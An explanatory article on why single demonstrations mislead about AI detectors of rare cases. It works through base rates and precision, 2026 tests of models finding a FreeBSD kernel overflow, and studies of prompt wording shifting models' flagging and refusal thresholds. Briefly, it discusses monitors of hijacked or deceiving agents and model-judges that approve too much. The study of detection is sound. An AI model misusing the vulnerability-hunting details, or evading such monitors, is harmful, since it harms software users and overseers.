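# Why single-example demonstrations mislead about how well AI models detect rare cases

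## How a detector's errors are counted, and why rarity matters

A detector is a model, or a system built on one, that checks items and flags those that appear to belong to a particular class. Spam filters have done this for decades. Developers and security teams now also use large language models to detect security flaws in code, dangerous requests, models that are deceiving their users, and AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) that have begun to misbehave. In most of these uses, nearly all the items checked are harmless.

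The evidence for a new detector often begins with a demonstration. Someone gives the model an item they already know belongs to the class it is meant to detect, and the model flags it, as happened with a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Working out what such a result shows requires a few terms and one formula.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

A positive is an item that truly belongs to the sought class, and a negative is an item that does not, whatever the detector makes of either. (Doctors use "positive" for the result of a test. Here it is a fact about the item.) A yes-or-no verdict can then turn out in four ways:

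- a true positive, or hit: the detector flags a positive;
- a false negative, or miss: the detector lets a positive pass;
- a false positive, or false alarm: the detector flags a negative;
- a true negative: the detector lets a negative pass.

Recall (r), which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of positives that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (f) is the share of negatives that it flags, and specificity is one minus f. Recall and the false-positive rate therefore have different denominators.

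Someone responding to an alarm needs to know the detector's precision, the share of flagged items that are truly positive. Precision is easy to confuse with recall, the share of positives that are flagged, because both are percentages and both sound like "how often the detector is right". The two can differ greatly because of prevalence (also called the base rate and written π), which is the share of positives among all the items the detector sees.

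Many detectors produce a score and then convert it into a verdict. For example, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, score the recorded tool calls of AI agents and flag a session when its score reaches a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and hits, and lowering it increases both. At the lowest threshold the detector flags everything, so its recall and false-positive rate are both 100%. A recall figure therefore gives very little information without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

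### From recall to precision

An item can end up among the alarms in only two ways. It can be a positive that the detector flags, which happens with probability πr, or a negative that the detector flags, which happens with probability (1 − π)f. Precision is the first probability as a share of the two together:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis into the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

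The example detector has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, so it catches 90% of positives and correctly clears 95% of negatives. At a prevalence of 1%, true positives make up 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 of all items and false positives make up 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495, so the precision is only 0.009 / 0.0585, or 15.4%. The counts below apply the same calculation to 100,000 items at three levels of prevalence.

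| Prevalence | Positives | Hits | Misses | Negatives | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 99,000 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 99,900 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

The detector is the same in every row. When the share of positives falls from 1% to 0.1%, the number of false alarms barely changes, because nearly all the items were already negatives, but the number of hits falls tenfold. Test sets tend to resemble the top rows of the table, where positives are common. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent-trace detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the items in test sets that mixed both classes. None of the evaluations varied that share.

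An alarm is still informative at a prevalence of 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged item is positive equal the odds before the alarm, π / (1 − π), multiplied by r / f. For the example detector, r / f is 18 at any prevalence, so even odds become 18 to 1, and the odds of 1 to 999 at 0.1% prevalence become about 1 to 55. In the second case, the flagged item is far more suspicious than it was but still almost certainly harmless. The detector reaches a precision of one half only where at least one item in nineteen is positive, a prevalence of about 5.3%. It may still be useful as a first filter at 0.1%, since it reduces 100,000 items to 5,085 and keeps 90 of the 100 positives, provided that someone has time to examine the 5,085.

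Anyone who knows what precision they need, p, can turn the formula round and ask what false-positive rate would deliver it:

f = πr(1 − p) / ((1 − π)p)

At a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 0.90, a precision of 50% requires a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, some 55 times lower than the example detector's 5%. A precision of 90% requires a rate of about 0.01%. Better recall can't substitute for a lower false-positive rate, because catching every positive would raise the example detector's precision at this prevalence only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

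All of this assumes that r and f stay the same when prevalence changes. Abbasi and colleagues explain that this holds if only the proportions of positives and negatives change, because the scores within each class, and so the share of each class above the threshold, stay the same. But the false-positive rate also depends on the population of negatives. At a single threshold, one of their detectors flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless items that closely resemble positives. Moving from the laboratory to a working system usually changes the population of negatives along with the prevalence.

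Prevalence is often a guess. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that must predict from an agent's early steps whether it will go on to act unethically, gives an example in which 8 of every 100 queries are malicious. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would then have a precision of only 44%. The 8% comes from studies of what users ask chatbots. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that this differs from the rate at which models misbehave, but uses it for lack of a closer proxy. At 1% prevalence, the same detector's precision would be about 8%.

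### The base-rate fallacy, from the clinic to the server log

Psychologists described this problem long before computer scientists did. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) warned the designers and users of diagnostic tests against judging a test by its hit rate alone. This error is an example of the base-rate fallacy, in which people focus on evidence about the case at hand and neglect how common such cases are.

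The best-known experiment is in Kahneman and Tversky (1973), *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They told one group of subjects that a set of personality sketches came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group that it came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Each subject read five sketches and gave the probability that each described an engineer. By Bayes' rule, a sketch that justified an answer of 50% in the first group justified about 84% in the second, but the average answers were 50% and 55%. When subjects had no sketch, they correctly answered 30% and 70%. For one sketch that contained nothing relevant to the man's profession, the median answer was 50% in both groups. The subjects understood the base rate but mostly ignored it when they had a description of a particular person, even a useless one.

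Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, studied a version closer to detection. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a witness to a night-time accident identifies the cab as Green. The witness names either colour correctly 80% of the time. The odds that the cab was Green are 0.15/0.85 × 0.80/0.20, or 12 to 17, a probability of 41%. The median answer was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy and ignores the base rate. Bar-Hillel argued that people ignore the base rate because it describes cabs in general and so seems irrelevant to a question about one cab. She also cited the psychologist David Lykken's 1975 objection to firms that gave polygraph tests to their whole staff. If only a few employees are guilty of anything, most of those who fail even a very accurate polygraph will be innocent. A company that runs a deception detector on every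 output of a language model faces much the same problem.

Medical training does not remove the error. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, recount a study in which Casscells and colleagues asked physicians about a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive rate of 5%, the same figures as in the bottom row of the table above. The physicians had to estimate the chance that a person who tests positive has the disease. Assuming the test misses nobody, the answer is 2%, but only 18% of the physicians gave it, and 45% said 95%. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (2026) reported varying degrees of base-rate neglect in many surgeons' answers to clinical scenarios.

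Researchers disagree about how deep this failing goes. When Cosmides and Tooby put the physicians' problem in counts (one person in 1,000 has the disease, and 50 of every 1,000 healthy people test positive), 72% of their subjects solved it. Johnson and Tubau note that wrong answers vary with the format of the question, and that some people make the opposite error and report only the base rate, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to ignore it. Part of the difficulty seems to come from percentages, which obscure that 5% of the healthy and 100% of the sick are shares of groups of very different sizes. This is a good reason to report a detector's results as counts.

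Stefan Axelsson brought the argument into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), then developed it at greater length in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). An intrusion detection system reads a computer's activity logs and raises an alarm when they suggest a break-in. Axelsson imagined an installation with a few tens of workstations that writes a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions, so the prevalence is 2 in 100,000.

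At that prevalence, a detector that never misses and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000 has a precision of 66%. With a recall of 0.7, which Axelsson thought more realistic, precision is 58%. If the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, the security officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and precision is around 2% at best. The example detector would do far worse, with some 5,000 false alarms a day for fewer than two hits. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector much more than the ability to recognise an attack. He also proposed judging the number of false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to catch, because almost any detector looks good when its false alarms are compared with the number of harmless events.

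His inputs were assumptions, and he called the probabilities subjective. He also had no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations and factories. Those studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false. But his conclusion holds even if these inputs are considerably wrong. With ten times as many intrusions as he assumed and a recall of 0.7, the detector could still raise a false alarm on no more than about one harmless event in 7,000 if half its alarms were to be genuine.

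Axelsson then compared this requirement with published test results. Several systems had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, while a few came close to meeting the requirement. He was also wary of the good results. In the largest test, run for the American defence research agency DARPA, recall fell sharply on attacks the systems had not seen before, but their false-positive rates did not rise to match. He suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic.

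### What one hit measures

A successful demonstration on a single known case provides one true positive. It shows that the detector can flag that item under the conditions of the demonstration, so its recall on items of that kind is above zero. It doesn't show how far above zero, because a detector that catches only one such item in five will still pass a single trial 20% of the time.

The false-positive rate is unknown because the demonstration included no negatives. Prevalence is also unknown, and testing on chosen examples can't reveal it because it depends on where the detector will be used. Precision can't be calculated without both numbers. Suppose three detectors all flag the demonstrated item: the example detector, one with the same recall but a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and one that flags everything. If one item in a thousand is positive, their precisions are 1.8%, 90% and 0.1%,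 respectively.

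## One FreeBSD flaw, tested from a single function to a whole kernel

During 2026, several groups tested AI models on one security flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common in servers and storage devices. Some gave the models only the faulty function. Others gave them a whole file, a subsystem or the entire kernel, the core of the operating system. The share of runs that found the flaw ranged from all to almost none, largely because the groups set up their tests differently.

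When FreeBSD's file server checked the signature on an incoming network request, a function named `svc_rpc_gss_validate` copied part of the request into a 128-byte buffer. It never checked whether the length stated by the sender would fit in the buffer, so an overlong request could overwrite the memory next to it.

FreeBSD (2026) announced the repair on 26 March under the identifier CVE-2026-4747 and credited Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, "using Claude". On 7 April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, used the flaw to showcase Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to selected organisations. The model started with a program's whole source code and ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Many copies of it then searched one file each, and a final copy reviewed the reports. The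 team gave each copy a one-paragraph prompt that amounted to a request to find a vulnerability.

Each success took a good deal of searching. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, a related operating system, cost just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious bug there cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues said that figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

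### The function on its own

The security company AISLE, which sells a system that uses several AI models to find and patch software flaws, doubted that discoveries like this one needed a restricted model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave just the faulty function, without the rest of its file, to eight cheap models, most of them free to download. Each model got a single question and no tools. Fort told them in the prompt that the function handles credentials from the network and that the length field comes from the incoming packet. All eight found the overflow, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

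The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* soon brought the result to a general audience. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cited AISLE's replications and argued that there was no reason to think Mythos was unique. Fort was more careful than some of his readers. He wrote that the scores were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, that he had not tested them with tools, and that Mythos was almost certainly very capable. He argued that a well-designed system would narrow the search to the right function anyway, and that a cheap model could take over from there.

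Still, the test covered eight models with one true positive each. Giving the models the function also left out the search, much as quoting the $50 run leaves out the other $19,950. The flaw was easy, too. When Fort gave the same eight models the OpenBSD bug, which depends on how very large numbers wrap around, only one recovered the full chain of reasoning. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw critical, judged the OpenBSD code robust.

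### The repaired function

Chase Brower tested the missing negative case by giving the repaired FreeBSD function to GPT-OSS-20b, the smallest of AISLE's eight models. He pointed out on X that it still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this "a very fair test". AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions of the function, and Fort added the results to his post on 9 April.

The models flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. The table below compares these results with those for a harmless piece of Java code that Fort had used in the original post.

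| Model | Vulnerable function flagged | Repaired function flagged | Harmless Java code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | flagged |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | flagged in 1 of 4 runs |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | flagged |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | cleared |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | cleared |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | cleared in 4 of 4 runs |

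The models in the bottom three rows flagged both the vulnerable and the repaired version of this function every time, so their alarms gave no information about whether it had been repaired. Their usual reason for flagging the repaired version was that a negative length could get past the new check, which is wrong because FreeBSD stores the length as an unsigned number. GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes, but three runs are too few to show that it is reliable. A model that wrongly flagged the repaired function one time in three would still clear it in all three runs about 30% of the time.

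The Java code seems to build a database query from a user's input, which would be a serious flaw, but it discards the input first. Fort included it because a tool that flags everything is useless at scale, so AISLE was considering false alarms from the beginning. But a single negative example can mislead about false alarms, as a single positive can about recall. The three models that cleared the Java code every time flagged the repaired FreeBSD function every time, and GPT-OSS-120b did the reverse.

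For the same reason, the 12 false alarms in 18 runs don't imply a false-positive rate of 67% for code in general. All 18 runs tested the same negative, a patched twin, which is the repaired version of a vulnerable piece of code. It is a hard case because it differs from the original by little more than an added check. Ordinary functions are probably easier to clear. De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, measured that difference for another small model on real security fixes. A random vulnerable function scored higher than a random harmless one 73% of the time. Against repaired versions, the figure was 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

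### The whole file

On 17 April Semgrep published a test that gave the models more code to read. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools that compete with AISLE's, and each company's conclusions suited its product. AISLE concluded that the system around the model, which is what it sells, matters more than the model. Semgrep is known for conventional analysis, and it concluded that language models work best after such analysis has picked out suspicious places. Both companies published their prompts and results, so outsiders can check them.

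Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes eight runs with each of five models, first on the whole file containing the flaw and then on the function alone. The models included three of the leading commercial models at the time.

| Model | Whole file: flawed function named first | Whole file: named, but not first | Function alone: named first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
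| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

(The last figure is uncertain. Semgrep's run-by-run list gives DeepSeek four successes on the function alone, its totals give three, and its text gives none.)

With the whole file, only 2 of 40 runs named the right function first, and 10 named it at all. With the function alone, about 35 of 40 runs succeeded. The second test is more lenient than it seems, because a model given only one function can hardly name the wrong one. Gemini's eight successes are of this kind. In its scoring key, Semgrep marks them as identifying the right function but no mechanism, although it writes in the text that Gemini also recognised the nature of the bug.

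Opus and GPT-5.4 each identified the function and part of the mechanism of the FreeBSD flaw in all eight runs when given only that function and a plain prompt. Semgrep's conclusion that none of the models found the flaws without extremely revealing hints is therefore too strong for this flaw. The two models missed Semgrep's top score because it required the exact limit on the length or the size of the overflow, whereas AISLE counted any model that found the overflow. AISLE's FreeBSD prompt pointed to the relevant variable but didn't describe the error. Semgrep's criticism that AISLE gave its models a precise description of how the vulnerability works fits the OpenBSD test better, where AISLE told the models to consider numbers wrapping around.

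Semgrep did show that success on the function doesn't carry over to the file. But every prompt in its test asked the model to "find the vulnerability", which presupposes that there is one, and every item contained one. Semgrep listed an acceptable false-positive rate among the things that matter, but measured only hits. Its results still hint at a false-positive problem, because the model led with some other supposed bug in 35 of the 40 whole-file runs. Semgrep didn't report whether any of those bugs were real.

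A scanner can also examine a file in pieces. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security, another company that sells such tools, had each model divide the file into chunks and then started a separate agent on each chunk. The flawed function was chunk 30 of 42, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found the flaw in all three runs. Both models mostly failed on Semgrep's whole-file test, so the way a system divides the code can make a large difference. But the method also checks 41 other chunks, and Vidoc didn't report how many alarms those produced. The example detector from the previous section, with its false-positive rate of 5%, would raise about two false alarms on them, and a detector that flagged two-thirds of them would raise about 27.

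David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a more controlled version in May. They gave each model the relevant files and tools for reading them, withheld all hints about the flaw, and checked by hand whether the model had found the right one. GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts. A model reported as Claude Opus 4.7 found it once, although the identifier listed in the paper belongs to the much older Claude Opus 4. Kimi K2 never found it and proposed other flaws in the same code instead, even though it had found the flaw in all three of AISLE's runs on the isolated function.

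The test also covered five other bugs linked to Mythos, and the FreeBSD flaw was the easiest. It accounted for four of the six successes in 54 attempts, and in four of the other five tasks no model found the assigned bug. David and Gervais note that their tasks had no matched negatives either, so they couldn't estimate how often the same models would report bugs in clean code.

### Every file in the kernel

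AISLE answered the objection about hand-picked code by building a scanner. Fort's *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a deliberately simple program that puts every file through three steps. First, a cheap model writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. A model then uses that briefing and some worked examples to look for bugs. Finally, each finding goes through several rounds of review aimed at rejecting it, supported by a text search of the whole codebase, and a further model call makes the final decision.

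Fort first tested the program on the file with the known flaw, using both the original and repaired versions. He ran each of six models three times on each version. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the original and wrongly reported it in one of 18 on the repaired file. Three of the models had also been tested on the isolated function, so their results can be compared more fairly. Given the function alone, those three found the flaw in nine of nine runs and raised four false alarms in nine. Given the whole file in nano-analyzer, they found it in six of nine runs and raised one false alarm in nine. GPT-OSS-20b, the model whose error Brower had exposed, went from three false alarms in three runs to none.

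This is the best evidence in either post for Fort's claim that the system matters more than the model, because the models stayed the same while their error rates changed. The numbers are small, though. Fort also describes a result on the repaired file as clean if it has no finding related to CVE-2026-4747, so the false-alarm figure leaves out any false alarms elsewhere in the file's 1,653 lines.

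Fort also disclosed how he chose the scanner's other test case. AISLE had earlier found 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Nano-analyzer reliably detected a handful of them, and he picked the one on which it did best. He added that it would probably miss many of the others.

Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model. The scan took ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review, though he warned that many were wrong. His team sorted them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 using coding assistants. Some were real and new. FreeBSD's maintainer for the network file system confirmed a bug in the same subsystem as the original flaw, and the FreeBSD security team began investigating a memory error that appears to have been in the kernel for about 26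 years. All of AISLE's scans and benchmarks that weekend cost less than $100.

Finding unknown bugs is much harder to dismiss than recognising a known one, because no one could have tailored the prompt to them. But Fort didn't report how many of the 30 to 40 best findings were real, so even their precision is unknown. The rest went unexamined and may include real bugs as well as false alarms. He also didn't say whether the full scan flagged CVE-2026-4747. He argued that pointing the scanner at any directory containing the vulnerable file gives the same result, because it handles each file separately. That is true for detecting the flaw, but false alarms accumulate as files are added. Even if there were 900 surviving findings, each in a different file, the scanner would have raised an alarm on fewer than 3% of the 35,000 files, yet that would still mean hundreds of alarms.

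### An independent replication

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar reran AISLE's published scanner with models that fit on a home graphics card. Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b both found the flaw when given only the file that contains it. The researcher then scanned the file's whole subsystem, about 50 files and 20,000 lines, as someone hunting for new bugs might.

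With Gemma, the scan produced 157 candidates, of which 30 survived review. The known flaw was not among them. Gemma had examined the right function but reported a length check that wasn't there, so it dismissed the overflow before the review began. The researcher checked all 30 remaining candidates against the source code and found one real defect, a precision of about 3%. The defect was an unrelated error that could make the system lock up.

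GPT-OSS-20b produced 173 candidates, of which 21 survived review. Again, the survivors were mostly noise and did not include the target flaw. This time the flaw did reach review, but the scanner dropped it after the three rounds returned "uncertain", "valid" and "uncertain".

The scan with Gemma left 30 findings in about 50 files. At that rate, AISLE would have had about 21,000 findings in the full kernel rather than hundreds. The two scans used different models, which may explain part of the gap, but they also covered different code. The subsystem handles network data and is full of buffers and lengths, so much of it resembles vulnerable code even where it is safe, while many kernel files have little that an attacker could reach. A false-alarm rate measured over the whole kernel would therefore be a poor guide to the rate in the parts people most want to check.

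The table puts all these tests side by side.

| Test | What the model was given | Negatives | Hits on the known flaw | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE, first test | the function, with context | none | 8 of 8 models | could not occur |
| AISLE, after Brower's objection | the function before and after repair | 1, tested 18 times | 18 of 18 runs | 12 of 18 runs |
| Semgrep, function | the function | none | about 35 of 40 runs | could not occur |
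| Semgrep, file | the whole file | none | 2 of 40 runs (10 if later mentions count) | not checked; 35 runs led with another bug |
| Vidoc | the file in 42 chunks | 41 chunks, results not reported | 6 of 6 runs | not reported |
| David and Gervais | the relevant files and reading tools | none | 4 of 9 runs | not measured |
| AISLE's scanner, one file | the file before and after repair | 1, tested 18 times | 13 of 18 runs | 1 of 18 runs |
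| AISLE's scanner, kernel | about 35,000 files | nearly all of them | not reported | unknown share of hundreds of findings |
| clearbluejar, Gemma | about 50 files | nearly all of them | 0 of 1 run | 29 of 30 findings |

We know the precision of a search through mostly harmless code only for the last row, because one person read every finding there.

### When one run misleads

The miss in the last row turned out to be a fluke. clearbluejar at first concluded that Gemma wasn't up to the task, then scanned the flawed file 17 more times, and Gemma found the overflow every time. Repeating the review step also changed the result for GPT-OSS-20b, with the finding surviving in 11 of 14 tries.

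In Semgrep's tests, by contrast, GPT-5.4 put the right function at the top of its answer on its first attempt at the whole file, but did so in only one of the next seven. Someone who had tried each set-up once would have reported that Gemma couldn't find the flaw and that GPT-5.4 could. Both first runs were misleading, though the two set-ups differ too much to rank the models.

False alarms vary in the same way, and a single run can't show whether a false alarm will recur. When clearbluejar gave the vulnerable and repaired code to five local models, four told them apart and Gemma 4 31B wrongly flagged the repair. In six more runs, Gemma correctly judged the repaired code safe every time. By contrast, AISLE reproduced Brower's false alarm from GPT-OSS-20b in all three of its runs.

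The 29 false alarms are stronger evidence than the missed flaw, even though both came from one scan. The scan included only one trial on the flawed file but about 50 on other files, so a chance error on one of those would hardly change the total. However, the repeat runs covered only the flawed file, so nobody knows how many of the 29 false alarms would recur.

Running a detector several times and keeping everything it flags at least once catches more flaws but also produces more false positives. If the runs are independent, a detector that finds a flaw two times in three will find it at least once in three runs 96% of the time, but a false-positive rate of 5% per item will grow to 14%. Requiring a majority of runs to agree avoids this increase, but a majority vote discarded GPT-OSS-20b's correct finding.

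### The system and the model

AISLE's later results partly support its view that good searching can make up for a less capable model. In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort counted the eight security advisories that FreeBSD issued in April 2026. Three credited AISLE, for flaws that Anthropic hadn't reported, and two credited Carlini using Claude. Fort added the March advisory for CVE-2026-4747 to Anthropic's total and called it a tie at three each. According to AISLE, its system found its three flaws on 13 April, less than a week after the Mythos announcement. Its researchers verified them before reporting them, and FreeBSD released fixes for all three on 29 April.

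The maintainers of this heavily examined codebase accepted these flaws, which were previously unknown. That answers the complaint that AISLE could only recognise bugs someone else had located. But AISLE found them with its full commercial system, not with nano-analyzer, and it didn't say which models it used beyond calling them far cheaper. The counts also don't include the wrong candidates its researchers had to discard.

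Better support comes from outside the company. De Wachter and colleagues tested a small model that could barely distinguish flawed code from the repaired version, yet they used it to search more than 4,000 projects and confirmed 187 memory errors. Conventional analysis chose the places to look, and the model only ranked them. The team thinks this suggests that the system's design matters more than the model's size, but notes that it didn't compare models of different sizes. It also relied on stronger coding agents and human reviewers to rule out false alarms. AISLE's team had likewise used more capable coding assistants to check the top 30 to 40 findings from its cheap model.

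When finding flaws, Mythos may also differ most from earlier models in how often it raises false alarms. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. It did find a clear jump in writing working attacks. A later test of a different kind of flaw, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, also suggests this. Mythos ranked in the upper half for precision but 15th of 17 for recall, although Semgrep scored it by a different method from the others and had entered a product of its own. If Epoch AI is right, AISLE's eight-out-of-eight result compared cheap models with Mythos on the ability where they were already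 closest to it. None of the tests in the table ran Mythos on the repaired function.

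## Leading questions: how wording changes the number of alarms

Semgrep asked the models to "find the vulnerability" when testing them on the FreeBSD flaw, and AISLE told its models that the length field came from the network. Both are leading questions, meaning prompts that presuppose or hint at the answer. A leading question may help a model tell flawed code from sound code, or it may just make the model flag more code of both kinds. A test that contains only flawed code can't distinguish these two effects.

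### Discrimination and readiness to flag

Psychologists separate these effects with signal detection theory. In the theory's usual form, every item produces a signal, and the detector flags any item whose signal exceeds a cut-off. The signal strengths of positives and negatives form two bell curves of equal width. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) applies this form to a memory test.

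The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the detector tells the classes apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A detector with a lower criterion flags more readily. Together they determine both rates:

recall = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-positive rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

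Here Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into the share of a bell curve that lies below it. The reverse function is z, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Anyone who has measured both rates can therefore work back to the two quantities:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-positive rate)]

The example detector, with its recall of 90% and false-positive rate of 5%, has a d′ of 2.93 and a criterion of 0.18. Suppose a leading question lowers the criterion to −0.50 without changing d′. Recall rises to 97.5%, but the false-positive rate more than triples, to 16.8%. At a prevalence of 1%, precision drops from 15.4% to 5.5%.

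A tester who has only positives can measure only recall. Recall determines d′/2 − c but not d′ and c separately, so higher recall could come from a larger d′, a lower criterion c, or both.

### The same code in different surroundings

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured both rates while changing only the wording of the question and keeping the code, system instruction and answer format fixed. They gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and the harmless, repaired version of each. The neutral prompt was "Review the following code to identify whether it is safe or vulnerable."

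Two of the other prompts stated a consequence before that request. The gain version began "Correctly identifying safe code keeps the development pipeline running smoothly" and then mentioned delays from false alarms. The loss version began "Failing to identify vulnerable code can result in a security breach". The table shows the results for GPT 5.2, with d′ and the criterion calculated from the published rates.

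| Prompt | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90.09% | 85.98% | 51.1% | 0.21 | −1.18 |
| Gain | 69.05% | 67.05% | 50.7% | 0.06 | −0.47 |
| Loss | 90.53% | 88.74% | 50.4% | 0.10 | −1.26 |

From the gain version to the loss version, recall rose by 21.5 points and the false-positive rate by 21.7. The criterion shifted substantially, while the differences in d′ are about what chance would produce with 435 functions in each class. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, recall rose by 13.6 points and the false-positive rate by 18.7. Most of the gap came from the gain version, which lowered recall by an average of 25 points compared with the neutral prompt, while the loss version hardly changed recall.

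The team also had 1,242 vulnerable Java functions with no harmless counterparts. On these, switching from the gain to the loss version raised GPT 5.2's recall from 44% to 72%. Anyone who tested only on these functions could have reported that the loss version made GPT 5.2 a much better detector.

Another pair of prompts changed the task from "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" to "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines". The second wording, which is close to "find the vulnerability", raised recall by an average of 16 points over the neutral prompt, but false alarms also rose. Claude's recall was 17 points higher with the second wording than with the first, and its false-positive rate was 23 points higher.

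Even a remark about the programmer could have a large effect. Llama 3.3 flagged 39% of the vulnerable functions when the prompt credited them to a long-time contributor with thousands of accepted changes, and 85% when the prompt credited them to a newcomer whose earlier work had been rejected as inefficient. Its false-positive rate rose from 35% to 80%.

The researchers also tested anchoring, the tendency of an earlier judgment to pull a later one towards it. They told the models that the code "was marked SAFE in an automated security analysis", or that it was marked VULNERABLE. With the VULNERABLE label, Claude's recall was 89% instead of 61%, and its false-positive rate was 84% instead of 51%. GPT 5.2 and Mistral Small 3 flagged fewer functions with that label, both vulnerable and safe, although Mistral flagged more when the prompt said only that the code "did not pass" its pre-merge checks.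 A tester can't assume that a given model's answers will shift in the direction a hint suggests.

Across all 48 combinations of model and prompt pair, each extra percentage point of recall came with about one extra percentage point in the false positive rate. Precision mostly stayed between 49% and 55%. Half the functions were vulnerable, so a detector that flagged at random would have had a precision of 50%.

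The models could barely tell the two versions of a function apart under any prompt, so d′ was close to zero. When d′ is that low, recall and the false-positive rate are nearly equal and have to rise and fall together. None of these wordings made the models much better at this very hard task, but the experiment doesn't show whether wording would change d′ in a detector that works.

The better evidence for that comes from Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They counted each dangerous request as a positive and each refusal as a flag, then varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. The 13 models they tested had an average d′ of about 2.4. The average criterion was 0.30 with prompts about refusing harmful requests and 0.55 with prompts about answering directly, and it was lower with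 the refusal prompts for every model. More detailed prompts also lowered the criterion, from 0.51 to 0.36, with almost no change in d′.

At a d′ of 2.4, moving the criterion from 0.55 to 0.30 raises recall modestly, from 74% to 82%, but increases the false-positive rate by about two-thirds, from 4% to 7%. Wording also had some effect on d′, which averaged 2.46 for prompts about answering directly and 2.25 for prompts about relying on evidence. The results come mainly from ten open models, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three leading commercial ones on only 28 to 30 requests each.

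*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Changes meant to bias a model's answers moved the criterion in all 14 comparisons and d′ in only three.

### The lean a model starts with

GPT 5.2 still flagged 86% of the repaired functions under the neutral prompt, so a model can be strongly biased towards one answer even without a hint. Models that judge other models' work often have the opposite bias and approve too much.

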